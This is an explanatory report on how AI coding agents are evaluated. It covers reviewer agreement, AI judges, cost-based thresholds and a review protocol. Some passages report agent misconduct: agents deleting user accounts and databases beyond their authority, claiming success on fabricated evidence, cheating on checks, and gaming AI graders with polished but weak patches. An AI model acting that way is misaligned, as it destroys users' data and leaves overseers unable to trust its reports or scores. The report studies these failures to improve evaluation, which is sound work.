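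Merging the tags into broader classes raised agreement only from 55% to 62%, so most disputes were between tags in different classes. How much merging helps depends on which categories the reviewers confuse. In an invented example, two reviewers sort 100 failed runs by cause. They agree on 25 ignored instructions, 25 false assumptions and 20 faults in the environment, such as a server that was down. They disagree on whether another 26 runs were ignored instructions or false assumptions. In the last four, one reviewer blames the environment and the other doesn't. The disagreements are spread evenly.

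| Categories | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three kept separate | 70% | 0.54 |
| Ignored instructions and false assumptions merged | 96% | 0.88 |
| False assumptions and environment faults merged | 72% | 0.41 |

Merging categories never lowers raw agreement, but it can lower kappa, as in the last row, because chance agreement also rises. Agreement in the middle row looks excellent, but developers can no longer tell whether to make the agent reread its instructions or test its assumptions.

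Putting the categories in a fixed order also reduces disputes, because the order decides between two labels that both fit. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) had two AI reviewers work down a list of five failure types and assign the first that fitted. The reviewers agreed on 784 of 1,100 runs (71%, kappa 0.60). However, any later type that also fits goes unrecorded. If an agent edits the wrong files and then claims success without checking, only the wrong edits are recorded, so the count of unchecked claims is too low.

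The label that matters most may be whether the agent was at fault at all. In 1,733 of the BOBA failures, the first judge either suspected the benchmark was at fault or assigned no tag. A second AI judge then ran the code again. It found the test at fault in 795 cases and the agent at fault in 743, and left 195 undecided. Running the code is probably more useful than asking another reviewer to read it in such disputes.

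### A test with the answer known in advance

An evaluator can judge some conduct without a panel by arranging the task so that only one response is right. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) applied the gold patch before giving the agent the original bug report. The bug no longer existed, so the agent should have submitted nothing. Four models attempted ten such tasks five times each, and they edited the correct code in 60% (GPT-5) to 90% of their runs.

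In the shop, this would be like asking an agent to fix the postcode crash an hour after Ben had fixed it. Such requests are common. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports.

Counting every edit as an error leaves reviewers nothing to disagree about, but choosing that rule is itself a judgment. An agent might add a test to confirm that the bug is gone, which many engineers would welcome. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore ignored changes to tests, documentation and comments in a larger version of the experiment, with 200 tasks and five models. Their agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The more lenient rule may explain part of the difference from Mehta's result, though the models and tools also differed.

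The wording of the request had a large effect. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 60.5% of cases when it received only the bug report, in 36.5% when the instructions told it to edit the codebase, and in 88.5% when they told it to reproduce the bug first and make no change if it was already fixed. When the agent was told to edit the codebase and did so, it arguably followed its instructions.

An agent that never did anything would get a perfect score on this test. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested for the opposite mistake, using 150 tasks in which the earlier repair was faulty and the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. The instruction that reduced needless edits looked like a clear improvement on the first test, but it raised these figures to 81% and 94%.

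### Destructive and unauthorised actions

Severe misconduct is too rare to affect an average much. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the developer lost only effort or trust. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. *SNARE* (2026) cites incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases at working companies.

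In one of the 11 episodes, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent made a configuration change that replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that existing users' data was gone. The agent then proposed further changes that would have deleted the accounts again, but the developer noticed in time.

Whether an agent took an unauthorised action is a question of fact, so a majority vote is a poor way to judge it. If only one reviewer, Dev, objects that the agent deleted orders from a shop's database, the others probably missed that part of the log. Dev can point to the command, and the others can check whether anybody authorised it. If nobody did, his objection should stand, whatever the first vote was.

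An objection to an agent's conduct must be well founded. Nearly half of the candidate episodes in Tang and colleagues' study failed the check against the conversation, most often because the AI had flagged an agent for not doing something the agent might have done outside the recorded chat. One reviewer's suspicion should therefore be investigated before the episode is judged a failure.

An evaluator can't settle the question from the agent's own account either. In *Failure as a Process*, agents claimed success based on fabricated evidence in 26% of the failed runs. To find out whether an agent deleted something, an evaluator has to look at the commands the agent ran and the state of the system afterwards.

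Reviewers also have to decide how to treat near misses. The second set of changes to the user accounts did no damage because the developer stopped it, so it would get the lowest rating on a severity scale based on damage. But the agent had proposed the same destructive step after being told about the damage it had done the first time. Many engineers would consider that at least as serious as the original mistake.

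## Can an AI judge stand in for the panel?

Evaluators rarely have enough experts to review every run, so many use an AI judge, a model that reads an agent's work and gives a verdict. The case for using one is strongest when it can demonstrate a fault by running code. On questions of taste, AI judges have agreed poorly with experts, who have often disagreed among themselves.

### How evaluators build and check an AI judge

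An evaluator starts by writing the criteria. If the instruction is only to judge whether the online shop's patch is good, the AI judge has to set its own threshold for severity, as a human reviewer would. A better instruction specifies what counts as a fault, how severe it must be, and what evidence the judge must cite.

The evaluator also decides what the judge can see, and a judge that gets only the changed lines can't discover the duplicated helper. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its AI investigators the whole repository and a working environment, where they could run tests and examine earlier attempts. This helped them distinguish gaps an agent could fill by reading nearby code from requirements no agent could have known.

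A model may give different verdicts on the same patch, so evaluators often run the judge several times. Repetition reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. If the judge misreads a patch in 70% of runs, a majority of five runs will be wrong 84% of the time.

The last step is to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels that weren't used to design it. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-Judge, an early AI judge with six ways of prompting a model for a score. It chooses between the 57 possible combinations by trying each on ten labelled examples. If 57 judges guessed "pass" or "fail" at random, the best of them would match at least eight of the ten labels about 96% of the time. A high score on those ten examples is therefore weak evidence that the chosen combination works, and it needs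 to be tested on other labelled examples.

### What noisy labels do to a judge's score

Held-back labels still contain the mistakes of the people who wrote them. In an invented example, Ana judges 100 patches and gets 80 right. The evaluator treats her verdicts as ground truth and scores other judges by how often they match her.

| Judge | Matches Ana | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 80 | 100 |
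| A judge that repeats all 20 of Ana's mistakes and makes no others | 100 | 80 |
| Ben, who is as accurate as Ana but errs independently | 68 | 80 |
| AI judge X, which avoids all of Ana's mistakes but makes 12 of its own | 68 | 88 |
| AI judge Y, which repeats all of Ana's mistakes and adds 32 | 68 | 48 |

The perfect judge scores only 80, and a judge can beat that only by repeating some of Ana's mistakes. An evaluator who relied on these scores would prefer the copy of Ana to the perfect judge.

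Ben matches Ana on the 64 patches that both get right and the four that both get wrong. AI judge X is more accurate than either maintainer, and AI judge Y does slightly worse than a coin toss, but both match Ana exactly as often as Ben does. The evaluator might therefore report that each judge had reached human-level agreement.

The evaluator could find the difference by investigating the 32 patches on which X and Y each disagree with Ana, for example by running the code, but not by collecting more labels from her. X would be right about 20 of its 32 patches and Y about none.

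### SWE-Judge matched people who barely agreed

SWE-Judge's prompts ask a model to do one of the following:

- rate the code directly, with or without a reference solution
- reconsider an earlier rating
- compare the code with the reference
- write tests and predict whether the code would pass them
- list what makes the reference correct and look for those properties in the code.

The model never runs the tests it writes. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as the judge. They compared the judge's average kappa with individual annotators to the annotators' average kappa with each other.

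| Material | Judge and annotators | Annotators and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python snippets | 0.241 | 0.257 |
| Code for cards in a trading card game | 0.351 | 0.305 |
| Patches from automatic repair tools | 0.667 | 0.601 |
| Written summaries of code | 0.046 | 0.155 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the tool could become a reliable substitute for human evaluators of generated code and repairs, though not of summaries. The result for repairs gives this some support, because the annotators agreed fairly well. The result for Python snippets gives almost none, because the annotators' kappa was 0.257. That is a very low standard for a judge to meet, and a judge could match it while being as inaccurate as Y. The grading scale may partly explain the low kappa, since annotators graded the snippets from 0 to 4 and ordinary kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement.

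Full pull requests are harder to judge than snippets, and human raters may disagree too much about them for their labels to be usable in testing an AI judge. This happened to Dautovi and Wu when they wanted labels from two raters to test their tool, VeeReview.

### AI investigators and engineers on the same 286 tasks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a better comparison because AI investigators and panels of engineers examined the same material, although that material was the benchmark's tasks and not an agent's work.

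An automated filter first checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two reviews of the flagged tasks then ran in parallel. In one, AI investigators audited each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. In the other, five trained engineers reviewed each task. They formed a first opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch, and could then consult the AI pipeline's analysis before assigning labels.

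| | AI investigators and a researcher | Panels of five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Low-coverage tests | 4.1% (about 30 tasks) | 9.4% (about 69 tasks) |

The engineers' judgments overlapped with the AI pipeline's fault categories in 74% of cases. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which can pass incomplete work.

OpenAI does not say how many tasks both reviews judged broken, but the totals imply between 163 (200 + 249 − 286) and 200. The reviews therefore disagreed on 49 to 123 of the 286 tasks. Even with 49 disagreements, raw agreement would be 83%, and kappa would be only about 0.51 because two reviews that each judged most of the flagged tasks broken would often agree by chance.

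The engineers may have counted more broken tasks because they noticed real flaws that the AI investigators missed. OpenAI leans towards this explanation, describing the AI-assisted labels as conservative because they captured the same broad problems but missed some additional ones that the engineers saw. It also reports that "not broken" was not the most common human label for any flagged task.

But the engineers may have had a lower threshold for calling a task unfair. OpenAI does not state how it combined five engineers' labels into one verdict, and the total could depend heavily on the method. The AI investigators also had instructions and tools for resolving ambiguity from the surrounding code, so they may have accepted tasks that an engineer would call unfair.

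The engineers' count of low-coverage tests seems more credible than the AI pipeline's. The pipeline worked partly from records of failed attempts, which are useful for finding tests that are too strict. A test that is too lenient lets wrong solutions pass, so an investigator who starts from failures has less reason to look at it.

The 74% overlap doesn't show that either review was accurate. The engineers could read the AI analysis before they finished, so its influence may explain some of the agreement. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so both counts leave out any flaws in those tasks.

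A counterexample could often settle a disputed task when another vote would not. If someone writes an obviously incomplete patch that passes the tests, the tests are too weak, whatever the panel thought. A sound patch that fails shows that the tests are too strict, although people might still disagree about whether the patch is sound. AI investigators are well suited to finding counterexamples because they can write and run many patches.

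### Judging research proposals

Nobody can tell whether a research proposal is a good idea by running it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

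Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure comes from about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, they treated the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate how often other experts would agree, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the confident researcher.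 The proposal with the higher score was the one the confident researcher preferred 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. A judge that guessed at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The real margin of error is probably wider, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

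Noisy labels explain little of the gap between the model and the researchers. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and the labeller and the other researchers are equally accurate and err independently, each must be right about 87% of the time to agree 77% of the time. A perfect judge would score 87%, and a judge that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. However, the assumption that one proposal is really better may be wrong. Some of the researchers' disagreements came from misreading the text, but others were about how well a technique would work.

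Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, the model matched only about four of the other 18 labels. This pattern looks more like a specific bias than a general inability to judge research, and an evaluator might be able to correct it.

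Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. When the models explained their choices, they often referred to techniques that particular researchers liked. A model could raise its score by favoring those techniques without getting better at judging research, much as an AI judge could match Ana more often by copying her mistakes.

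One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made much effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. More effort seemed to help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, guessing could easily produce a score as low as about 40%, so the rerun is better evidence that progress has stalled than that Astra does worse than guessing.

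AI models show a similar weakness in a related skill, choosing research questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses in which AI's taste in experiments now exceeds a human expert's, so whether models have this weakness may depend on the field and on how the test defines taste.

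A larger benchmark would narrow the margin of error. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from papers submitted to a conference, with the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. But however large the benchmark, even a perfect judge will fail to match many of the labels if reviewers would often have given the same proposal different scores.

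### What evaluators gain, and how a judge can mislead them

An AI judge can save experts a lot of time. Based on the time allotted, the researchers in the TASTE study spent about 90 hours to produce 92 usable comparisons. OpenAI's panels completed 1,430 reviews, five for each flagged task. An evaluator can rerun an AI judge whenever a new agent appears or a criterion changes, but would struggle to recruit the same engineers every month.

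AI judges are also consistent in some ways. They apply the same instruction to the thousandth patch as to the first, and they don't get tired. But the effect of order in TASTE shows that an irrelevant detail can change the verdict. Different models can also disagree with each other. The two AI judges that Cuadron and Gupta compared chose the same tag for only 55% of failures.

The strongest argument for AI judges is that they can run the code. An AI judge could try a postcode from every region the shop delivers to, which a human reviewer is unlikely to do. If the new function garbled one, anybody could repeat the test, so the finding would not depend on trusting the judge. The judge loses this advantage if it is given only the text of the patch, as in SWE-Judge.

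An AI judge may share blind spots with the agent it assesses, especially if the same model does both jobs. If the model doesn't search for an existing helper when it writes the shop's patch, it may not search for one when it reviews the patch either. In that case the judge would make more mistakes on the agent's work than on human work, so the held-back labels should cover some of the agent's own patches. Different models can also make the same mistakes, as GPT-6.1 Sol may have done when it repeated all four of Claude Opus 5.5's apparent false alarms about strict tests.

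A judge may also favour code written in a familiar style. TASTE can't show whether models prefer their own writing, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. An evaluator can test for a style preference by changing the names, comments and layout in a patch without changing what the code does. If the judge's verdict on a correctness criterion changes, the judge is responding to style.

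The risk grows when developers use an AI judge to train agents as well as to evaluate them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a warning from the security company Gray Swan that training can teach a model to satisfy a check without doing the work. In Gray Swan's tests of ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

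An agent can get a high score from an AI judge without cheating, for example by adding confident explanations and tidy comments to a weak patch. The commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but it is compatible with Astra's low rate of outright cheating.

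Even a fairly accurate judge is vulnerable to an agent that gets many attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 10% of faulty patches. If an agent submits ten different faulty patches and the judge's mistakes are independent, at least one will pass 65% of the time. Training an agent against the judge can have a similar effect over far more attempts, because it reinforces whatever the judge passed. An error rate measured before training may therefore be much too low afterwards. The evaluator needs new human labels for the trained agent's work to check this, and it would be safer to score the agent with a judge that wasn't used in its training.

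## How should a threshold be set, and disagreement reported?

The evaluator has to decide how much evidence of a fault is enough to record a failure, whether people or an AI judge review the work. If the evaluator can say how bad it would be to record a false failure and how bad it would be to miss a real one, they can calculate an agreement threshold instead of picking a round number.

### Working out the bar from costs

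Suppose that missing a real failure costs M, a false alarm costs F, and a run has probability p of being a real failure. Passing the run has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a failure is as bad as flagging a successful run, the evaluator should flag any run that is more likely than not to be a failure. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold drops from 50% to 10%.

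Medical researchers also use this reasoning in reverse. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The threshold is easy to confuse with the ratio of the costs. An example in scikit-learn's documentation makes a miss five times as costly as a false alarm and gives the threshold as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6.

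How serious a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on what the evaluation is for. A company deciding whether to let an agent change its payment system unsupervised might consider a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, while a developer comparing two versions of an agent might weight them equally. The same reviews can therefore justify different thresholds. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call the threshold "a policy determination".

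### A share of votes is not a probability

If one reviewer in three objects to a patch, the probability that it is faulty depends on how accurate the reviewers are and how common faults are, so it is not necessarily 33%. The table assumes, as in the earlier panel calculations, that each reviewer independently notices 70% of faults and objects to 10% of sound patches.

| Objections | Share of votes | Probability of a real fault if 20% of patches are faulty | Probability if 5% are faulty |
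|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| One of three | 33% | 16% | 4% |
| Two of three | 67% | 80% | 46% |
| All three | 100% | 99% | 95% |

With a 10% threshold, one objection is enough to record a failure if 20% of patches are faulty, but the evaluator should require two if only 5% are. If false alarms and missed failures are equally bad, the same drop in faulty patches raises the requirement from two objections to three. So as agents improve, an evaluator with the same reviewers and the same view of how bad each error is should require more agreement before recording a failure.

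The formula also assumes that the question has a correct answer. On matters of taste, such as the online shop's duplicated helper, the share of engineers who object is itself what the evaluator wants to know. The agreement threshold then reflects how much objection a team will tolerate.

### Voting and adjudication

A majority vote takes little work to compute and is easy to check, and a forceful reviewer can't sway colleagues who vote independently. But Paun, Carpenter and colleagues point out in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that it assumes all reviewers are equally skilled. It also discards the size of the majority. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) object in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that an image six of ten experts call positive gets the same label as one that all ten call positive.

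Adjudicators can look at the evidence instead of counting opinions, and they need to review only the disputed cases. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* describes a test of an eye-disease camera in Liberia. Two optometrists independently graded each patient's images, and a senior retina specialist decided the cases where they disagreed.

Adjudication can also repair a bad rule. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, found contradictory criteria that came from merging several physicians' lists. In a case about postpartum depression, a penalty for recommending more caffeine contradicted another criterion. A physician resolved the conflict by limiting the penalty to cases where the recommended amount exceeded an appropriate range for breastfeeding.

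The main objection to adjudication is that an adjudicator is only one more expert. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that a different adjudicator might have chosen the other label. An adjudicator who sees only disputes will also never find a fault that everyone missed. Adjudication is therefore most convincing when the adjudicator can point to something others can check.

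### Delphi rounds and their definitions of consensus

In a Delphi study, experts rate items independently and usually anonymously, see a summary of the group's ratings or arguments, and then rate the items again. If Chloe finds that the shop's new function garbles postcodes, the other reviewers learn this from the summary, and anonymity keeps them from deferring to whoever is most senior.

Reviewers may change their ratings to match the majority rather than because of evidence. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, describe research in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. They add that some experts may side with the majority just to finish the process. An evaluator can reduce this risk by circulating reasons without vote counts, and should keep the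 original ratings either way.

Delphi studies provide many precedents for a numerical agreement threshold. Of the 287 that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 81% defined consensus as percentage agreement. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* cites a review of 100 Delphi studies in which the median threshold was 75%. But *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that thresholds in one review ranged from 20% to 100%. These conventions don't show that 75% is the right threshold for agent failures.

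Some of the detailed rules are more useful than the percentages:

- *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80% of participants to agree and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly. The extra condition prevents a large majority from hiding serious opposition.
- *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* set its bar at 85%. Items with 70% to 85% agreement went to another round, and the study reported those that never reached consensus as areas of divergence instead of dropping them.
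- *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* gave its 70% bar as head counts, which were 12 of 16 participants in one round and 8 of 11 in the next. In a panel of five, bars of 65%, 75% and 80% all mean four people.

### Estimating reviewers' errors and the right answers together

An evaluator who knows neither which runs failed nor how accurate the reviewers are can estimate both using the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The method starts with a guess, then alternates between using the estimated failures to score the reviewers and using those scores to improve the estimate of which runs failed.

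*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) provides data for a worked example. Three readers independently checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 workers in asbestos mines and mills for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. None of the workers had a definitive diagnosis.

1. Start with the majority vote. At least two readers reported thickening in 76 men, or 4.5%. If those 76 are the true cases, Reader 1 missed 14.5% of them and wrongly reported 1.4% of the other men. The rates are 25.0% and 3.7% for Reader 2, and 15.8% and 1.3% for Reader 3.
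2. Take a man whom only Reader 1 reported. The probability that he has the condition and that the readers would respond this way is 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.250 × 0.158 = 0.0015. The probability that he doesn't have it and that they would respond this way is 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.0127. The chance that he has the condition is therefore 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0127), or about 11%.
3. Do the same for every combination of reports and add up the probabilities for all the men. The expected number of cases is now 79.7, of which Reader 1 missed 13.8. Reader 1's estimated miss rate rises from 14.5% to 17.4%.
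4. Update the other rates in the same way, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Walter and Irwig ultimately estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of cases. The last column of the table shows the result of applying step 2 to these estimates.

| Who reported thickening | Men | Probability after one pass | Probability with the final estimates |
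|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | 11% | 27% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | 2% | 6% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | 10% | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 98% | 99% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 90% | 95% |
| All three | 34 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With a 10% threshold, a clinic would follow up a report from Reader 1 alone but not one from Reader 2 alone. A simple vote would treat the two reports the same. Paun and colleagues compared six statistical models for combining reviewers' judgments with majority voting and found that the models that allowed for differences between reviewers generally did best.

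The estimates can be imprecise even with a lot of data. Only about 90 of the men had the condition, so Reader 1's miss rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. An evaluator with 20 failed runs would learn even less about each reviewer.

The model also assumes that, given the true answer, reviewers err independently. With three reviewers, it has seven unknowns and only seven independent counts to estimate them from, so the data can't test that assumption. A fourth reviewer would make a test possible. If a whole panel overlooked the garbled postcodes, the model would calculate that the patch was almost certainly sound, just as it gives a near-certain result for the men in the table's first row.

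On matters of taste, the model can treat a different standard as inaccuracy. Walter and Irwig warn that observers who often disagree with the majority may be using different criteria.

Items with known answers help anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two AI classifiers, starting from 400 human labels.

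### Should evaluators keep the disagreement?

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that people often label things differently because several answers are plausible, and that evaluators should keep the differing labels. If Ana keeps objecting to duplicated code and Ben to unrequested edits, the agent's developer can learn more from their separate votes than from a single verdict. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends resolving disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, but recording disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience.

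Scoring systems against the share of experts who chose each label, instead of the majority label, can also change which system ranks first. Lionetti and colleagues scored medical-image classifiers both ways. The rankings often differed, sometimes including first place, and those based on vote shares changed less when the researchers resampled the annotations.

Elangovan and colleagues show how disputed items can hide a real difference in skill. They compared AI models with three radiologists at spotting support devices, such as tubes, on X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. Where the five agreed, the three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, and two leading models scored more than 22 points lower. Where the five split three to two, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of about 0.76. A single score for all the X-rays would have combined cases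 where the radiologists were clearly better with cases where one vote decided the "correct" answer.

There are two good reasons to set a decision rule in advance. A team has to either merge a patch or not, and if a benchmark published only vote distributions, each company could choose the threshold that made its own agent look best. Neither reason justifies deleting the votes afterwards. An evaluator can use the rule for the headline result and release the individual votes so that others can apply a different rule.

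Reviewers also need a way to say that they would accept either answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting them select every answer they consider reasonable, because a forced choice hides their uncertainty. In a study of toxic comments, the AI judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

### Precedents in medical evaluations of AI

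HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. According to *RubricsTree* (2026), its consensus subset includes only criteria on which a panel of physicians strongly agreed, such as when to refer someone to emergency care.

People who agree on a criterion may still disagree about whether a response meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements on 34 of these consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Because most cases had only two graders, the overall figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.36. Engineers who agree that agents should reuse existing code may likewise disagree about whether a particular patch does so.

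Evaluators can also check experts' criteria against outside evidence. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the criteria in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for an expert-agreement threshold. In this benchmark of medical advice, three physicians independently rated the appropriateness of each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, and 3 or less means a doctor should not. A rating of 1 or 9 means the wrong choice could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise drops one level, for example to moderate.

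Requiring unanimity for the worst errors seems to contradict the cost formula, because those are the errors an evaluator most needs to catch. But NOHARM still counts an error when physicians disagree about its severity. That is a sensible compromise for agents too, because one hesitant reviewer can lower a serious fault's severity rating without removing the fault from the count.

Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count any ratings within two points of each other as agreement. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement even though they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure shows that the physicians agreed on what to do, but it doesn't show that they agreed on how much harm a mistake would cause.

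### A protocol for 200 agent runs

Suppose an evaluator has the patches and logs from 200 runs of an agent maintaining the shop's software, and wants to know how often the agent fails. The procedure below uses five reviewers, and its results are invented.

1. Run a pilot. The reviewers judge 20 other runs and discuss every disagreement. The evaluator rewrites the question wherever they understood it differently, and leaves these runs out of the results.
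2. Fix the question. "Would you refuse to accept this work until something is fixed?" Reviewers see the request, patch, log and codebase. They can answer "yes", "no", "either is defensible" or "not enough information", and anyone who answers "yes" has to identify the fault and its severity.
3. Mix in 30 runs with planted faults and 30 that are known to be good. The good ones need careful checking, because even merged code can be faulty. If a reviewer finds 21 of the 30 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%.
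4. Repeat ten runs some weeks later, slightly disguised, to see whether reviewers agree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.
5. Set the rule before anyone sees the results. Here, the evaluator decides that a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 20%. If a reviewer makes a claim that somebody can test, such as that the agent deleted orders, the test result overrides the vote.
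6. Collect the ratings independently, with the agent's name hidden and the runs in a different order for each reviewer.

This takes 1,350 reviews after the pilot, or about 340 hours at 15 minutes each.

Suppose the controls show that reviewers catch 70% of faults and wrongly object to 10% of good runs, and that reviewers object in 220 of their 1,000 reviews of the agent's runs. Correcting for both error rates gives an estimated failure rate of (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 20%. At that rate, a run that one of five reviewers objects to has a 2% chance of being a real failure. The chance rises to 31% with two objections and 91% with three, so two objections are enough to meet the 20% threshold.

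The evaluator needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the reviewers' errors are independent, two objections is the right threshold whenever a miss is between about 2 and 46 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Objections needed | Runs counted as failures | Share of 200 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 105 | 52.5% | 46–59% |
| Two of five (the chosen rule) | 52 | 26% | 20–32% |
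| Three of five | 35 | 17.5% | 13–23% |
| Four of five | 21 | 10.5% | 7–16% |
| All five | 7 | 3.5% | 2–7% |

The evaluator prefers false alarms to misses, so it chose a rule that flags 26% of the runs although the estimated failure rate is 20%. The report should therefore give both figures. The evaluator should also publish the individual votes and the results of the controls.

The intervals assume that the 200 runs are independent. If they are five attempts at each of 40 tasks, the evaluator should calculate the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. Wu and colleagues resampled related items together in this way.

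The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of reviewers. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) checked for this by removing one annotator's judgements from each item and recalculating its results from the other four.

### When agreement is too low to use

Fixed cut-offs for kappa are largely arbitrary, so a more practical test is whether the conclusion holds after small changes. If leaving out one reviewer reverses which of two agents looks better, the votes aren't enough to rank them.

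The controls help to locate the problem. If reviewers miss many planted faults, the evaluator needs clearer instructions or different reviewers. If they do well on the controls but disagree about the agent's runs, they may lack information or be applying different standards from one another.

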